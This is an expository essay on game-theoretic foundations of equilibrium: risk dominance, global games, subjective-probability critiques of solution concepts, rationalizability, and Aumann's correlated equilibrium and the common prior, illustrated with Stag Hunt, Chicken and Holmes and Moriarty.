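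A rival approach, which grew out of work by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in 1986, allows this inference. But if the other friend had the option of staying at home, the same reasoning would lead them both to the film. Under this approach, both events must therefore count as solutions of the original game, and the choice between them depends on the setting. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (2025) continues this approach with axioms that select connected sets of equilibria, and a game can have more than one such set. Van Damme considers the two approaches coherent but incompatible with each other.

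Henk Norde and colleagues showed in 1996 that a theory that selects a single equilibrium in every game must violate Peleg and Tijs's consistency axiom. The axiom requires that when some players are committed to their parts of a solution, the remaining parts are a solution of the game the other players face. Suppose a theory selects only Stag in Stag Hunt. We can embed Stag Hunt in a larger game whose only equilibrium has the two hunters choosing Hare, so the theory must prescribe Hare there. Once everyone else is committed to that equilibrium, the hunters face the original Stag Hunt, and consistency requires Hare to be a solution of it, contradicting the theory's choice of Stag alone. The same argument works against selecting only Hare.

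### Other routes to risk dominance

Some of the best support for risk dominance comes from models that don't use Harsanyi's initial beliefs. In the early 1990s several economists studied populations whose members usually choose a best reply to what the others are doing but occasionally make mistakes. If 30 hunters all hunt hare, about 20 must switch by mistake before hunting stag becomes a best reply. If they all hunt stag, about 10 mistakes are enough to make hunting hare a best reply. As mistakes become rarer, the population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

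*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) shows that attitudes to risk can reverse this. If every mistake is equally likely, the paper's formula implies that a large population will mostly hunt stag when its members prefer an even chance of 4 or 0 to a certain payoff of about 2.5. In Harsanyi's theory, they would value that chance at exactly 2, because payoffs already include attitudes to risk. The reversal is therefore relevant when the numbers stand for something like food or money. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that a population with mixed attitudes to risk can also split permanently into groups that keep to different actions.

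These results are about what populations do over a long time. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave an argument that applies to two strangers who meet once. Suppose a hunter who chooses hare gets x if the other does too and x + 1 if the other hunts stag, so that x = 2 gives the usual Stag Hunt. Each hunter observes x with a small error and, before observing it, considers every value from −1 to 4 equally likely.

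If x is above 3, hunting hare is better whatever the other does. Now consider a hunter who observes almost exactly 3. The other's observation is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is roughly an even chance, at least, that the other will hunt hare. The hunter then expects at most 2 from Stag and about 3.5 from Hare, and so hunts hare. That makes hare the better choice at slightly lower observations, and the reasoning spreads downwards. It stops where an even chance of each action makes the hunter indifferent:

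½ · 4 = ½(x + 1) + ½x, which gives x = 3/2.

Similar reasoning starts below 0, where hunting stag is always better, and extends upwards to the same point. So both hunters should hunt stag if they observe less than 3/2 and hare if they observe more. The risk-dominant equilibrium also switches from Stag to Hare at 3/2, since a hunter who departs alone loses 3 − x at Stag and x at Hare. In the usual Stag Hunt x is 2, so they should hunt hare.

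This is a much better argument than the tracing procedure. It doesn't assume that the hunters will reach an equilibrium, only that they repeatedly discard strictly dominated strategies. Unlike the private terms in Harsanyi's 1973 model, the uncertain number affects both hunters. But they must know how the errors work, and must take seriously the possibility of values at which one action is always better. If they both know that x is exactly 2, neither action is strictly dominated, so they can discard nothing and all three equilibria remain.

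Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, extended this kind of reasoning to games with more actions, where it does not always select one equilibrium. Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, builds on a 2025 result by Veiel about two-player games in which a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other. Selection can fail if the players' improvements form a cycle. Golden proves that such a cycle requires at least three actions per player and six steps, and that it can't occur if each player's payoff is a number for their own action multiplied by a number for the other's.

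With more than two players, noisy payoffs and the tracing procedure can select different equilibria. Suppose three hunters each get 1 from hunting stag if all three do so and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always gives x. Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition, Stag risk-dominates Hare if (1 − x)² is greater than x, that is, if x is below about 0.38. With noisy payoffs, the hunters should choose Stag only if x is below 1/3. If x is 0.35, the tracing procedure selects Stag, while the noisy-payoff argument selects Hare.

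## Why not simply act on one's own beliefs about the other players?

A stag hunter would get opposite advice from Harsanyi's theories of 1988 and 1995. He could ignore both and estimate how likely the other hunter is to hunt stag. If he thinks the chance is above 2/3, he should hunt stag too. He can base his estimate on what he knows about her, about local hunters or about people in general, and he doesn't need to know whether they will reach an equilibrium.

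In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane and his colleague Patrick Larkey recommended that players act on their own beliefs in every game. In their view, a player can assign a probability to an opponent's choice just as she can to rain tomorrow, and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff. She does not need solution concepts, which are rules, such as Nash equilibrium, for picking out the reasonable outcomes of a game. In *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, Levi (1998) explains the reasoning. A player can use decision theory to work out what to do given her probabilities, but no principle of rationality determines which probabilities she should assign to other people's choices. Whether the others are rational is an empirical question, and so is whether they think she is rational.

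An example from von Neumann and Morgenstern shows the difference this makes. Sherlock Holmes is on a train to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, has seen him board and will follow in a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and each man must choose whether to get off there or at Dover. Holmes gets −100 if they choose the same station, 50 if he reaches Dover while Moriarty waits in Canterbury, and 0 if he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Moriarty's payoffs are the negatives of these. In the only equilibrium, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6 and Moriarty does so with probability 0.4. Holmes then escapes with probability 0.52 and has an expected payoff of −40.

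In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and hides while Moriarty's train rushes through. Hammond (1991) suggests in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour* that Holmes may have done better than the equilibrium by predicting that Moriarty would feel he had to reach Dover in time. If Holmes was 80% sure of this, getting off at Canterbury gave him an 80% chance of escape and an expected payoff of −20. A game theorist could object that the equilibrium strategy guarantees Holmes an expected payoff of −40 even if he has misjudged Moriarty, but the 80% should already allow for that possibility.

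According to Kadane and Larkey, some of game theory's main distinctions seem unimportant once players reason like this. Holmes does the same sort of calculation whether or not Moriarty's loss is exactly his gain, and whether he has one pursuer or several. It matters much more whether a game is played once or repeatedly, because an opponent's past choices are evidence about later ones.

### Harsanyi's answer

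Harsanyi replied in the same issue of the journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), where he wrote that rejecting solution concepts amounts to "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. In a passage quoted in Larrouy and Lecouteux's *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (2017), he said the task was to work out how to choose subjective probabilities "in a rational manner".

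A player who takes Kadane and Larkey's advice can still use the knowledge that an opponent is rational. In Levi's account, they want players to use all the empirical information they have, including Moriarty's rationality if Holmes knows of it. But they treat an opponent's rationality as one piece of evidence among others, whereas Harsanyi had claimed in 1966 that payoffs and mutual rationality are enough to determine the probabilities a player should assign to the opponent's choices.

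Harsanyi also made a more modest claim, that normative game theory can serve as a heuristic for forming reasonable expectations even if players don't expect each other to be completely rational. This is plausible for some games, but it gives little help when the equilibrium is mixed. In the lopsided Matching Pennies, suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will follow the theory and show heads with probability 1/3, and a 30% chance that she will choose without thinking, with heads and tails equally likely. He then expects heads with probability 0.383. He should therefore show heads, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for tails. He would be indifferent if he were sure that B would follow the theory, so the 30% chance that she won't determines his choice, and it would do so even if it were only 1%.

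Michael Rothkopf's *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983) proposed models of this mixed kind, in which competitors respond partly to a rational analysis of their situation and partly to other factors. Rothkopf was particularly interested in bidding, where a company that ignores its rivals' habits can lose a lot of money. His note was one of several that followed a brief further exchange: Kadane and Larkey's *Reply to Professor Harsanyi* (1982) and Harsanyi's *Rejoinder to Professors Kadane and Larkey* (1982). Alvin Roth's *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1983) brought in empirical results. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called the two approaches "virtually first cousins", but held that they differ in ways that matter to managers facing real decisions.

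Kadane and Larkey returned to the subject in 1983 with *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*. They blamed the persistence of the confusion on poor procedures for checking models against behaviour. The distinction between how people play and how they ought to play is a good, if limited, answer to Harsanyi, because Holmes can't use a theory of rational play to predict Moriarty without evidence that Moriarty plays that way.

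The weak point in Kadane and Larkey's position is that it leaves the player to come up with the probabilities. In a 1991 passage quoted by Larrouy and Lecouteux, Michael Bacharach and Susan Hurley complained that game theory becomes trivial if it simply assumes what the players initially believe. They said those beliefs should be "the central unknowns of the theory".

Kadane and Larkey saw that the origin of these beliefs needed explaining, and suggested looking to cognitive psychology. Larrouy and Lecouteux take up the suggestion with the theory that people predict one another by simulation. A hunter imagines having the other hunter's payoffs and her likely beliefs about him, works out what he would choose, and expects her to choose the same. His prediction will be wrong if he imagines the wrong beliefs or if she reasons differently from him, for example by always playing safe. To run the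 simulation, he also has to guess what she expects him to do, which is a large part of what he wanted to find out.

### Rational action and rational belief

Spohn reached a similar position in the same year by distinguishing rational action from rational belief. An action is rational exactly when it maximises expected payoff given the person's desires and beliefs, whatever they are. A belief is rational relative to the person's evidence. Someone who believes for no good reason that it will rain acts rationally in taking an umbrella, although the belief is irrational. Spohn regards game theory as the branch of decision theory that deals with people who apply decision theory to one another.

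Spohn argued that this leaves no room for special decision rules such as maximin, which Harsanyi's early postulates required in unprofitable games. The payoffs in a table are usually already averages over chance events such as the deal of the cards. A maximin player therefore averages over some uncertainties and assumes the worst about others, and the order in which she does this can change her choice. Suppose A can either take 1 for certain or bet that B's choice of heads or tails will match a later toss of a fair coin. The bet pays 4 if they match and 0 otherwise. If A averages over the coin first, the bet is worth 2 whatever B does, so he should take it. If he first assumes the worst about B for each result of the toss, the bet is worth 0, so he should take the 1. Spohn could find no principle that determines which order is correct.

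Spohn's main target was Harsanyi's claim that payoffs determine probabilities. Suppose A and B know each other's payoffs, know that they both maximise expected payoff, know that they know it, and so on. This may rule out some actions, but in many games it rules out none. Now suppose that their beliefs are also rational, and that neither has any other evidence about the other. Spohn points out that they can't deduce a probability from this evidence, and says he knows of no plausible principle of induction that would give them one. Adding that B knows A's beliefs are rational doesn't help, because rationality hasn't narrowed down what A might believe.

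Spohn admits that this isn't a strict proof, since someone might always propose another principle of rational belief. Harsanyi could offer his own postulates about expectations as such principles. But a principle of rational belief should be a rule for using evidence, and the postulate about irrelevant variables requires players to disregard some of their evidence, such as the sign on Schelling's blackboard.

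Spohn then proves that the players' conjectures form an equilibrium if each player also knows the other's conjecture. A knows what B expects him to do and that she will choose a best reply to it, so he gives positive probability only to her best replies. B reasons about A in the same way, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, as equilibrium requires.

It is much harder to see how the players could come to know each other's conjectures. Spohn imagines a player, Charlie, who thinks he can work out Lucy's conjecture and she can work out his, because they think alike and she knows roughly what evidence he has about her. He concludes that the two conjectures must be the equilibrium ones. But Charlie has reached this conclusion without using any of his evidence about Lucy. He assumed that she could work out his conjecture from that evidence, and then adopted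 a conjecture that doesn't depend on it.

Spohn's solution is to look for evidence outside the game. He says we know that other people are rational only through long experience of them, and the same experience might teach us what they do in games. In his example, two players repeat a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium. Each time, they choose a best reply to their current conjectures about each other. They revise these conjectures by Bayesian updating, so the conjectures eventually match how often the other player has chosen each action. The frequencies of their choices then approach those of the equilibrium. Little was known in 1982 about whether this would work in other kinds of game, and it would not help strangers, who have no such history to learn from.

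### What rationality rules out

In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out precisely what can be inferred from Harsanyi's "important piece of information". According to Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, the players' rationality and the information they have imply that they will choose rationalizable strategies, which need not form an equilibrium. Werner Böge and his students in Heidelberg had described essentially the same idea in the 1970s.

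A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some conjecture that is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. If A's conjecture gives positive probability to an action of B's, that action must be a best reply to some conjecture that B might hold about A. The actions in B's conjecture must be best replies to conjectures that A might hold, and so on without end. A's conjecture doesn't have to be true, and Sugden objects that it doesn't have to be based on anything either.

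Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argues that a player who chose a strategy that isn't rationalizable would contradict something she knows about the game, but that rationality alone gives no grounds for rejecting any rationalizable strategy. He presents this as an extension of the axioms of Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that a person whose preferences are consistent enough will choose as if maximising expected payoff. *Decisions in games* doubts that Savage's axioms can justify this kind of reasoning in games. One difficulty is that the axioms cover every bet a person might be offered, including bets on what B will do. If A actually held such a bet, his payoffs would change, and he and B would be playing a different game.

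We can find the rationalizable strategies by eliminating the others in rounds. Hammond defines the procedure recursively. Let R⁰ contain all of every player's actions, and let Rᵏ contain the actions that are best replies to at least one conjecture confined to the other players' actions in Rᵏ⁻¹. With finitely many actions, the procedure must stop, and the actions that remain are rationalizable. In two-person games, this is equivalent to repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies.

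In the following game, A chooses the row and B chooses the column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row 3 gives A more than Row 2 in every column, so he won't play Row 2. Without Row 2, B gets 3 from Column 1 in either remaining row, but 0 from Column 2 and at most 2 from Column 3. She will therefore play Column 1. A then gets 3 from Row 1 and 1 from Row 3, so he will play Row 1.

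This doesn't require common knowledge of rationality. B has to know that A is rational, and A has to know both that B is rational and that B knows A is rational. Some games take more steps to solve. Spohn gives a zero-sum game with four actions for each player that takes five.

Moderate confidence in each other's rationality is enough for the players to choose Row 1 and Column 1. Column 1 is best for B as long as she thinks the probability of Row 2 is below 1/2, and Row 1 is best for A as long as he thinks the probability of Column 2 is below 1/4. If A instead treated the three columns as equally likely, he would expect 5/3 from both Row 1 and Row 3 and have no reason to prefer either. In this game, Harsanyi was right that ignoring the other player's rationality would be a mistake.

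### When nothing is eliminated

The procedure eliminates no actions in Stag Hunt, because each action is a best reply to itself. It also eliminates none in the lopsided Matching Pennies, because the loop of beliefs that supports playing heads includes every action of both players. A hunter who uses all the information about rationality that Harsanyi wanted to preserve still has to estimate how likely the other is to hunt stag.

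Every action with positive probability in an equilibrium is rationalizable. Hammond proves this by noting that each such action is a best reply to the equilibrium conjectures, which give positive probability only to actions of the same kind, so none of them can be the first to be eliminated. Elimination therefore can never help players choose between equilibria, the problem Harsanyi worked on from 1975 onwards.

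It may not help when there is only one equilibrium, either. Hammond mentions Bernheim's treatment of Cournot's problem, in which several firms each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. A firm that expects the others to produce Q in total should produce (1 − Q)/2, so it should never produce more than 1/2. If there are two firms, each can work out that the other will produce at most 1/2, so each should produce at least 1/4. Each can then work out that the other will produce at least 1/4, so each should produce at most 3/8. Each further step halves the range, which shrinks towards the equilibrium output of 1/3.

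Adding a third firm stops the process at the first step. If each firm produces between 0 and 1/2, a firm's two rivals together produce between 0 and 1, and its best reply can be anything between 1/2 and 0. Every output between 0 and 1/2 is therefore rationalizable, although the only equilibrium is for each firm to produce 1/4. To predict that outcome, an economist needs to assume something about the firms besides their rationality. By contrast, Van Damme describes a class of games in which a higher action by one player makes the others want to choose higher actions too. If such a game has only one equilibrium, no other strategy is rationalizable.

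Players might even prefer to avoid an equilibrium. Bernheim gives an example in which the only equilibrium has both players using their second strategies, and each gets 3. If both use only their first and third strategies, each has to guess which one the other will choose, and each can expect 3.5 if they are equally good at guessing. The earlier game with Top, Middle and Bottom is similar. Equilibrium gives each player 1, while guessing between the four corners of the table gives each an average of 2. This weakens the idea that sensible players would want to end up in equilibrium, though it doesn't make the corner strategies more rational, since each player still has to hope to guess correctly.

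Bernheim regards the expectation of equilibrium play as a matter of psychology. He adapts Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two natives will probably both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows what the other is, neither place stands out. Equilibrium can guide players in the same way if they all expect it to, but some people would rather try to outwit their opponents, and expect their opponents to do the same.

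This leads Bernheim to a criticism that applies to Harsanyi's work on equilibrium selection. He argues that even a technique that always picked out one equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, relevant in practice only if it described something everyone already found salient. Very few hunters would find the output of the tracing procedure salient. Harsanyi could reply that he was describing ideally rational players, but they would still need a reason to expect one another to use that procedure.

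Rationalizability can also be too permissive, particularly in games with several stages. In Hammond's example, A can end the game at once, which gives him 2 and B nothing, or he can let B choose. B can then give him 3 and herself 2, or give him 1 and herself 3. She would take the 3, so A should end the game. But if B is certain beforehand that he will end it, she expects nothing whatever she plans, so planning to give him 3 is a best reply to that conjecture. A can therefore rationalize letting her choose by expecting her to have that plan.

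An obvious remedy is to delete weakly dominated strategies as well, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. B's generous plan is one of these. But Hillas and Kohlberg show that the result can depend on the order of deletion. They accept only one initial round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, after which players delete only strictly dominated ones. Other theorists have derived this rule by assuming either that the payoffs are slightly uncertain or that rationality is only almost common knowledge. The rule solves Hammond's example, because the first round deletes B's generous plan and A then ends the game, but it doesn't change the result in Stag Hunt.

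### Three or more players

With more than two players, which strategies are rationalizable depends on whether a player is allowed to believe that the others' choices are correlated. Suppose C, who isn't hunting, can place one of three bets on what A and B will do in Stag Hunt. The table shows his payoffs.

| C's bet | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | They split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 10 | 0 | 2 |
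| **Hare** | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| **Same** | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If C is sure that the hunters will do the same thing but has no idea which, he expects 6 from betting on Same and 5 from either of the other bets. But he can't hold this belief if he must treat their choices as independent. If he then thinks each hunter is equally likely to choose either animal, he expects them to choose differently half the time, so he expects 3 from Same and 3.5 from either of the other bets. He can think they will probably agree only if he is fairly confident which animal each will choose, and then he does better to bet on that animal. So Same is never a best reply when he treats their choices as independent.

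Bernheim and Pearce defined rationalizability with independent beliefs, which excludes Same. If we allow correlated beliefs, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, including Same. With two players, the definitions agree, because each player has only one opponent to think about. Hillas and Kohlberg trace the difference to geometry. The usual proof that a strategy is either strictly dominated or a best reply to some belief requires the average of any two permitted beliefs to be permitted too. Under each of the beliefs "both will certainly hunt stag" and "both will certainly hunt hare", the hunters' choices are independent, but averaging the two beliefs makes the choices correlated.

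Aumann argued that players should be free to hold correlated beliefs. Two opponents who went to the same school, for instance, may have similar dispositions. Hillas and Kohlberg quote Bernheim's 1986 reply that, in a purely strategic setting, the only substantive information is the game itself, and a player's school is extraneous. This sounds much like Harsanyi's postulate about irrelevant variables, which is surprising because Bernheim thought that rationality doesn't determine expectations.

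Hillas and Kohlberg have a better argument for correlation that doesn't involve schools. Suppose C knows that A and B have never met and will choose independently, but doesn't know whether rational people tend to play safe or to aim for the best joint outcome. If he found out that A had hunted stag, he would learn something about how rational people approach such games, and would become more confident that B had hunted stag too. His beliefs about the two are therefore correlated, even though they choose independently. To insist that his beliefs be independent, we would have to assume that he already knows how rational people play, contrary to what we supposed. Hammond also distinguishes C's belief from the much odder belief A would have if he thought his own choice was correlated with B's.

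### Theories that allow several strategies

The argument for equilibrium from a unique theory assumed that the correct theory recommends one strategy to each player. Van Damme considers theories that can recommend a set of actions to each player instead. Suppose the players know C, the collection of these recommended sets. A expects B to follow the theory, so his conjecture about her gives zero probability to any action the theory doesn't recommend to her. Van Damme allows any conjecture that meets this condition, because if the players had a reason to rule out a recommended action, a better theory would already have left it out.

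If B(C) is the set of all best replies to conjectures of this kind, the theory avoids defeating itself only if

C ⊆ B(C).

Every action the theory recommends must be a best reply to some belief in which the other players choose only recommended actions. Otherwise, the other players would know that a rational player wouldn't choose that action.

Exactly three theories pass this test in Stag Hunt. One requires both players to hunt stag, another requires both to hunt hare, and the third allows each player to do either. A theory that allowed A to do either but required B to hunt stag would fail, because A would then have no reason to hunt hare. In the lopsided Matching Pennies, only the theory that allows every choice passes. In the game that the players solved by elimination, the only theory that passes requires Row 1 and Column 1.

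If we combine all the theories that pass the test for a game, the result also passes, and it allows exactly the rationalizable strategies. So no self-enforcing theory can allow a strategy that isn't rationalizable. A theory could allow fewer strategies, as the first two theories of Stag Hunt do, but we would need a reason to leave out the rest.

We might also demand the converse, that a theory should recommend every best reply to the conjectures it permits. Van Damme isn't fully convinced, because some best replies are worse than others. B's generous plan in Hammond's example is a best reply only if she is sure she won't have to carry it out.

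To derive Nash equilibrium, van Damme assumes that a single list of mixed strategies, one for each player, describes everyone's beliefs. The test then requires each action with positive probability in the list to be a best reply to the rest of the list, which is the definition of Nash equilibrium. A theory of the lopsided Matching Pennies must now assign each player a probability of exactly 1/3 of showing heads, whereas without this assumption it had to allow anything.

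Van Damme introduces the single list to avoid discussing what players believe about one another's beliefs, but the list also rules out the reasoning that made the other strategies rationalizable. The loop in favour of heads depended on A thinking that B was wrong about him, and the hunters who failed to meet had different ideas about what B would do. Neither can happen if there is only one belief about each player and everyone knows it.

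## What must players believe for equilibrium to follow?

Van Damme derived Nash equilibrium by assuming that everyone holds the same belief about each player. A weaker assumption allows players to hold different beliefs, but only because they have different information. Game theorists call this the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine. Harsanyi introduced it for a different purpose, to analyse games in which the players don't know each other's payoffs.

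### Types and the common prior

Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) gives the example of two competing firms that don't know each other's costs. If A and B own the firms, A's best price depends on what he thinks B's costs are. It also depends on what he thinks she believes about his costs, on what he thinks she thinks he believes about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress.

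His solution was to give each player a type, which describes everything the player knows privately, including their own payoffs and their beliefs about the other player. Chance then draws a pair of types from a probability distribution that both players know, and each player sees only their own type. Suppose each firm has either low or high costs, with these probabilities:

| | B: Low costs | B: High costs |
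|---|---|---|
| **A: Low costs** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **A: High costs** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If A has low costs, he knows the top row applies, so he thinks there is an 80% chance that B has low costs too. B thinks the chance that A has low costs is 2/3 if her own costs are low and 1/4 if they are high. A low-cost A therefore thinks there is an 80% chance that B's estimate is 2/3 and a 20% chance that it is 1/4. Every further level of belief follows from the same four numbers in the table.

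The table is the common prior. Nobody has to believe that a lottery really took place. Harsanyi compared the table to the view of an outside observer who has all the information the players share but none of their private information.

Some beliefs don't fit any such table. If a high-cost B put the chance that A has low costs at 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the other beliefs stayed the same, no four probabilities would produce them all. Harsanyi called games with such beliefs inconsistent. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, he argued that theorists should use a consistent model unless they have a special reason not to, but he also showed how to extend his theory to inconsistent games.

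Harsanyi used Nash equilibrium to say how people would play the resulting game. Twenty years later, Robert Aumann used the common prior to derive a kind of equilibrium instead of assuming one.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, agreed with Kadane and Larkey that a player should assign probabilities to other people's choices, just as to anything else. But he thought Kadane and Larkey had ignored the fact that a rational player must consider how the others reason about him.

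In Aumann's model, a state of the world describes everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what each player does. Each player knows their own action and may know other things. Aumann assumes that the players have a common prior over the states and that every player maximises expected payoff in every state, which makes their rationality common knowledge. He proves that their actions then form a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which a player told only their own action has no reason to choose a different one.

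Aumann illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | B: Swerve | B: Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A: Drive on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the three cells without a crash are equally likely, and each driver learns only his own instruction. If A learns that he should swerve, he thinks B is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so he expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from driving on. If A learns that he should drive on, he knows that B will swerve, so he gets 7 from driving on and would get 6 from swerving. B is in the same position, so neither has a reason to disobey. Each driver expects 5 on average, for a total of 10. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives them a total above 9⅓.

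In Aumann's interpretation, each driver acts on whatever information they have, and the probabilities describe how that information varies, so the drivers don't need a mediator to tell them what to do.

The proof is short. Let P be a set of states that player i can't tell apart, and s the players' actions. Since the player is rational, switching to another action b can't help:

E[uᵢ(s) | P] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) | P].

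For each set P in which the player chooses a particular action a, we can multiply the inequality by the prior probability of P. Adding these weighted inequalities shows that the player would not gain on average by choosing b whenever they now choose a. So a player who knew only that they were supposed to play a would have no reason to switch. The weights come from the same prior for every player, so a single distribution satisfies the resulting inequalities for all of them.

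In the lopsided Matching Pennies, the theorem gives exactly the Nash equilibrium. Write HT for the prior probability that A shows heads and B shows tails, and so on. A's choice of heads is rational only if 2HH ≥ HT, and B's choice of tails only if 2HT ≥ TT. Similarly, A's choice of tails requires TT ≥ 2TH, and B's choice of heads requires TH ≥ 2HH. Together, these give

4HH ≥ 2HT ≥ TT ≥ 2TH ≥ 4HH.

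The chain ends where it began, so all its terms must be equal. The four probabilities are therefore 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, which means that each player shows heads with probability 1/3, independently of the other. This result astounded Sugden. The loop of beliefs that could justify any action no longer works, because both players' beliefs must now come from the same four probabilities.

In other games, Halpern and Moses (2018) explain in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, Nash equilibrium also requires the players' actions to be independent under the common prior. They are not independent in the Chicken example, because A thinks B will swerve with probability 1/2 when A swerves and with probability 1 when A drives on. If the actions were independent, A would have the same belief about B whatever A did. Every action A might take would then be a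 best reply to that belief, and the same would be true of B, so the beliefs would form a Nash equilibrium.

Strangers who choose separately may not choose independently, because the experiences that lead A to swerve may also give him evidence about how B will drive. Aumann regards independence as the special case. He thinks mixed Nash equilibria are rather unnatural because they imply that each player always knows what the others believe about his actions.

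Even with independence, the theorem doesn't help the hunters choose between stag and hare, since all three equilibria of Stag Hunt satisfy it.

Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze used the same assumptions in *Rational Expectations in Games* (2008) to ask what payoff a rational player can expect, given her own information. In a two-person zero-sum game, she can expect only her maximin payoff. In the lopsided Matching Pennies, each player must expect 2/3. A hunter in Stag Hunt, however, can rationally expect any payoff from 2 to 4, depending on how confident she is that the other will hunt stag. Aumann and Drèze say that these beliefs depend on the real-life context as well as the payoffs, whereas Harsanyi and Selten wanted expectations to depend only on the structure of the game.

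### Should rational players share a prior?

Aumann shows what can happen without a common prior in a zero-sum game where B pays A these amounts:

| | B: Left | B: Centre | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **A: Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **A: Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

A can guarantee 1 by playing Top, and B can limit her loss to 1 by playing Left. But suppose A is sure that B will choose Centre or Right. Whenever he plays Middle or Bottom, he thinks she is twice as likely to choose the column where he wins 9 as the one where he loses 9, so he expects to win 3. B can believe the opposite and also expect to win 3. Each is playing a best reply to their belief, and their rationality can be common knowledge. A common prior rules this out, because no single distribution can give both players a positive expected payoff in a zero-sum game.

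Aumann begins his defence of the common prior by distinguishing tastes from probabilities. We ask experts how likely things are, but not what our tastes should be, and we criticise people for wishful thinking. He argues that people with different information can reasonably assign different probabilities, but that "there is no rational basis" for people who have always had the same information to do so.

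Sugden replies that evidence may not determine a unique rational belief, as with the two doctors who read the same scan differently. According to Hanson (2006), Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul were not persuaded by Aumann's argument either. The objection is strong because Aumann's theorem requires more than rough agreement. In the lopsided Matching Pennies, even a small error about the other player's probability of showing heads upsets the equilibrium.

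Hanson argues that Bayesians who agree closely enough about where their priors came from can't have different priors. If A accepts that similar processes produced his prior and B's, and that those processes had nothing to do with which events are likely, he has little reason to trust his own prior more than hers. This is a good reason for humility, but A and B may also disagree about where their priors came from.

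Aumann claimed that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view of the world. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul considers two ways to understand the prior in Aumann's model and denies that either supports this claim. If the states only describe what the players believe now, there was no earlier stage at which they held a prior, so it is unclear what it means for them to share one. If there was an earlier stage, the players must have assigned probabilities to their own future choices. Gul considers this a problem in itself and calls this interpretation distinctly non-Bayesian.

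Aumann had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that the model represents the view of an outside observer who doesn't know what the players will choose, so the players remain free to choose. But this doesn't explain why the players' own beliefs should match the observer's probabilities.

In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) try to give the assumption a meaning without referring to an earlier stage, by treating it as a condition on the players' present beliefs. This seems reasonable, since in the example of the two firms we could check whether the owners' beliefs fitted a single table without asking whether there had ever been a lottery. However, this check wouldn't show whether owners whose beliefs didn't fit would be irrational.

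The check would also be difficult to carry out. Lipman (2003) shows that a common prior places almost no restrictions on beliefs up to any finite level. If we asked the owners what they believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on up to the hundredth level, their answers would hardly ever rule out a common prior. Even the inconsistent beliefs described earlier would usually pass, because a larger table with more types could reproduce them up to that level. So Aumann's theorem depends on a common prior that the players could never confirm by questioning each other.

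Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, suggests that players may hold the same beliefs because they reason in the same way. People with a common background might reason alike, but rationality does not require them to.

Aumann points out that without a common prior, in any two-person game with no weakly dominated actions, both players can think every outcome possible, and each can expect almost the highest payoff in the table. The theory's predictions are then weak, but this is not evidence that players share a prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* denies that anything can happen without a common prior, and looks for results that hold when priors differ.

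### Knowing each other's conjectures

Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players must know on a single occasion for Nash equilibrium to follow. They first note that if every player is rational and knows what the others will do, their actions form an equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are rational.

A player usually has only a conjecture about what the others will do. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. Spohn gave essentially the same argument in 1982.

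The theorem requires mutual knowledge, meaning that each player knows these things, but neither has to know that the other knows them. Many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had written that equilibrium requires common knowledge. The theorem doesn't require a common prior either.

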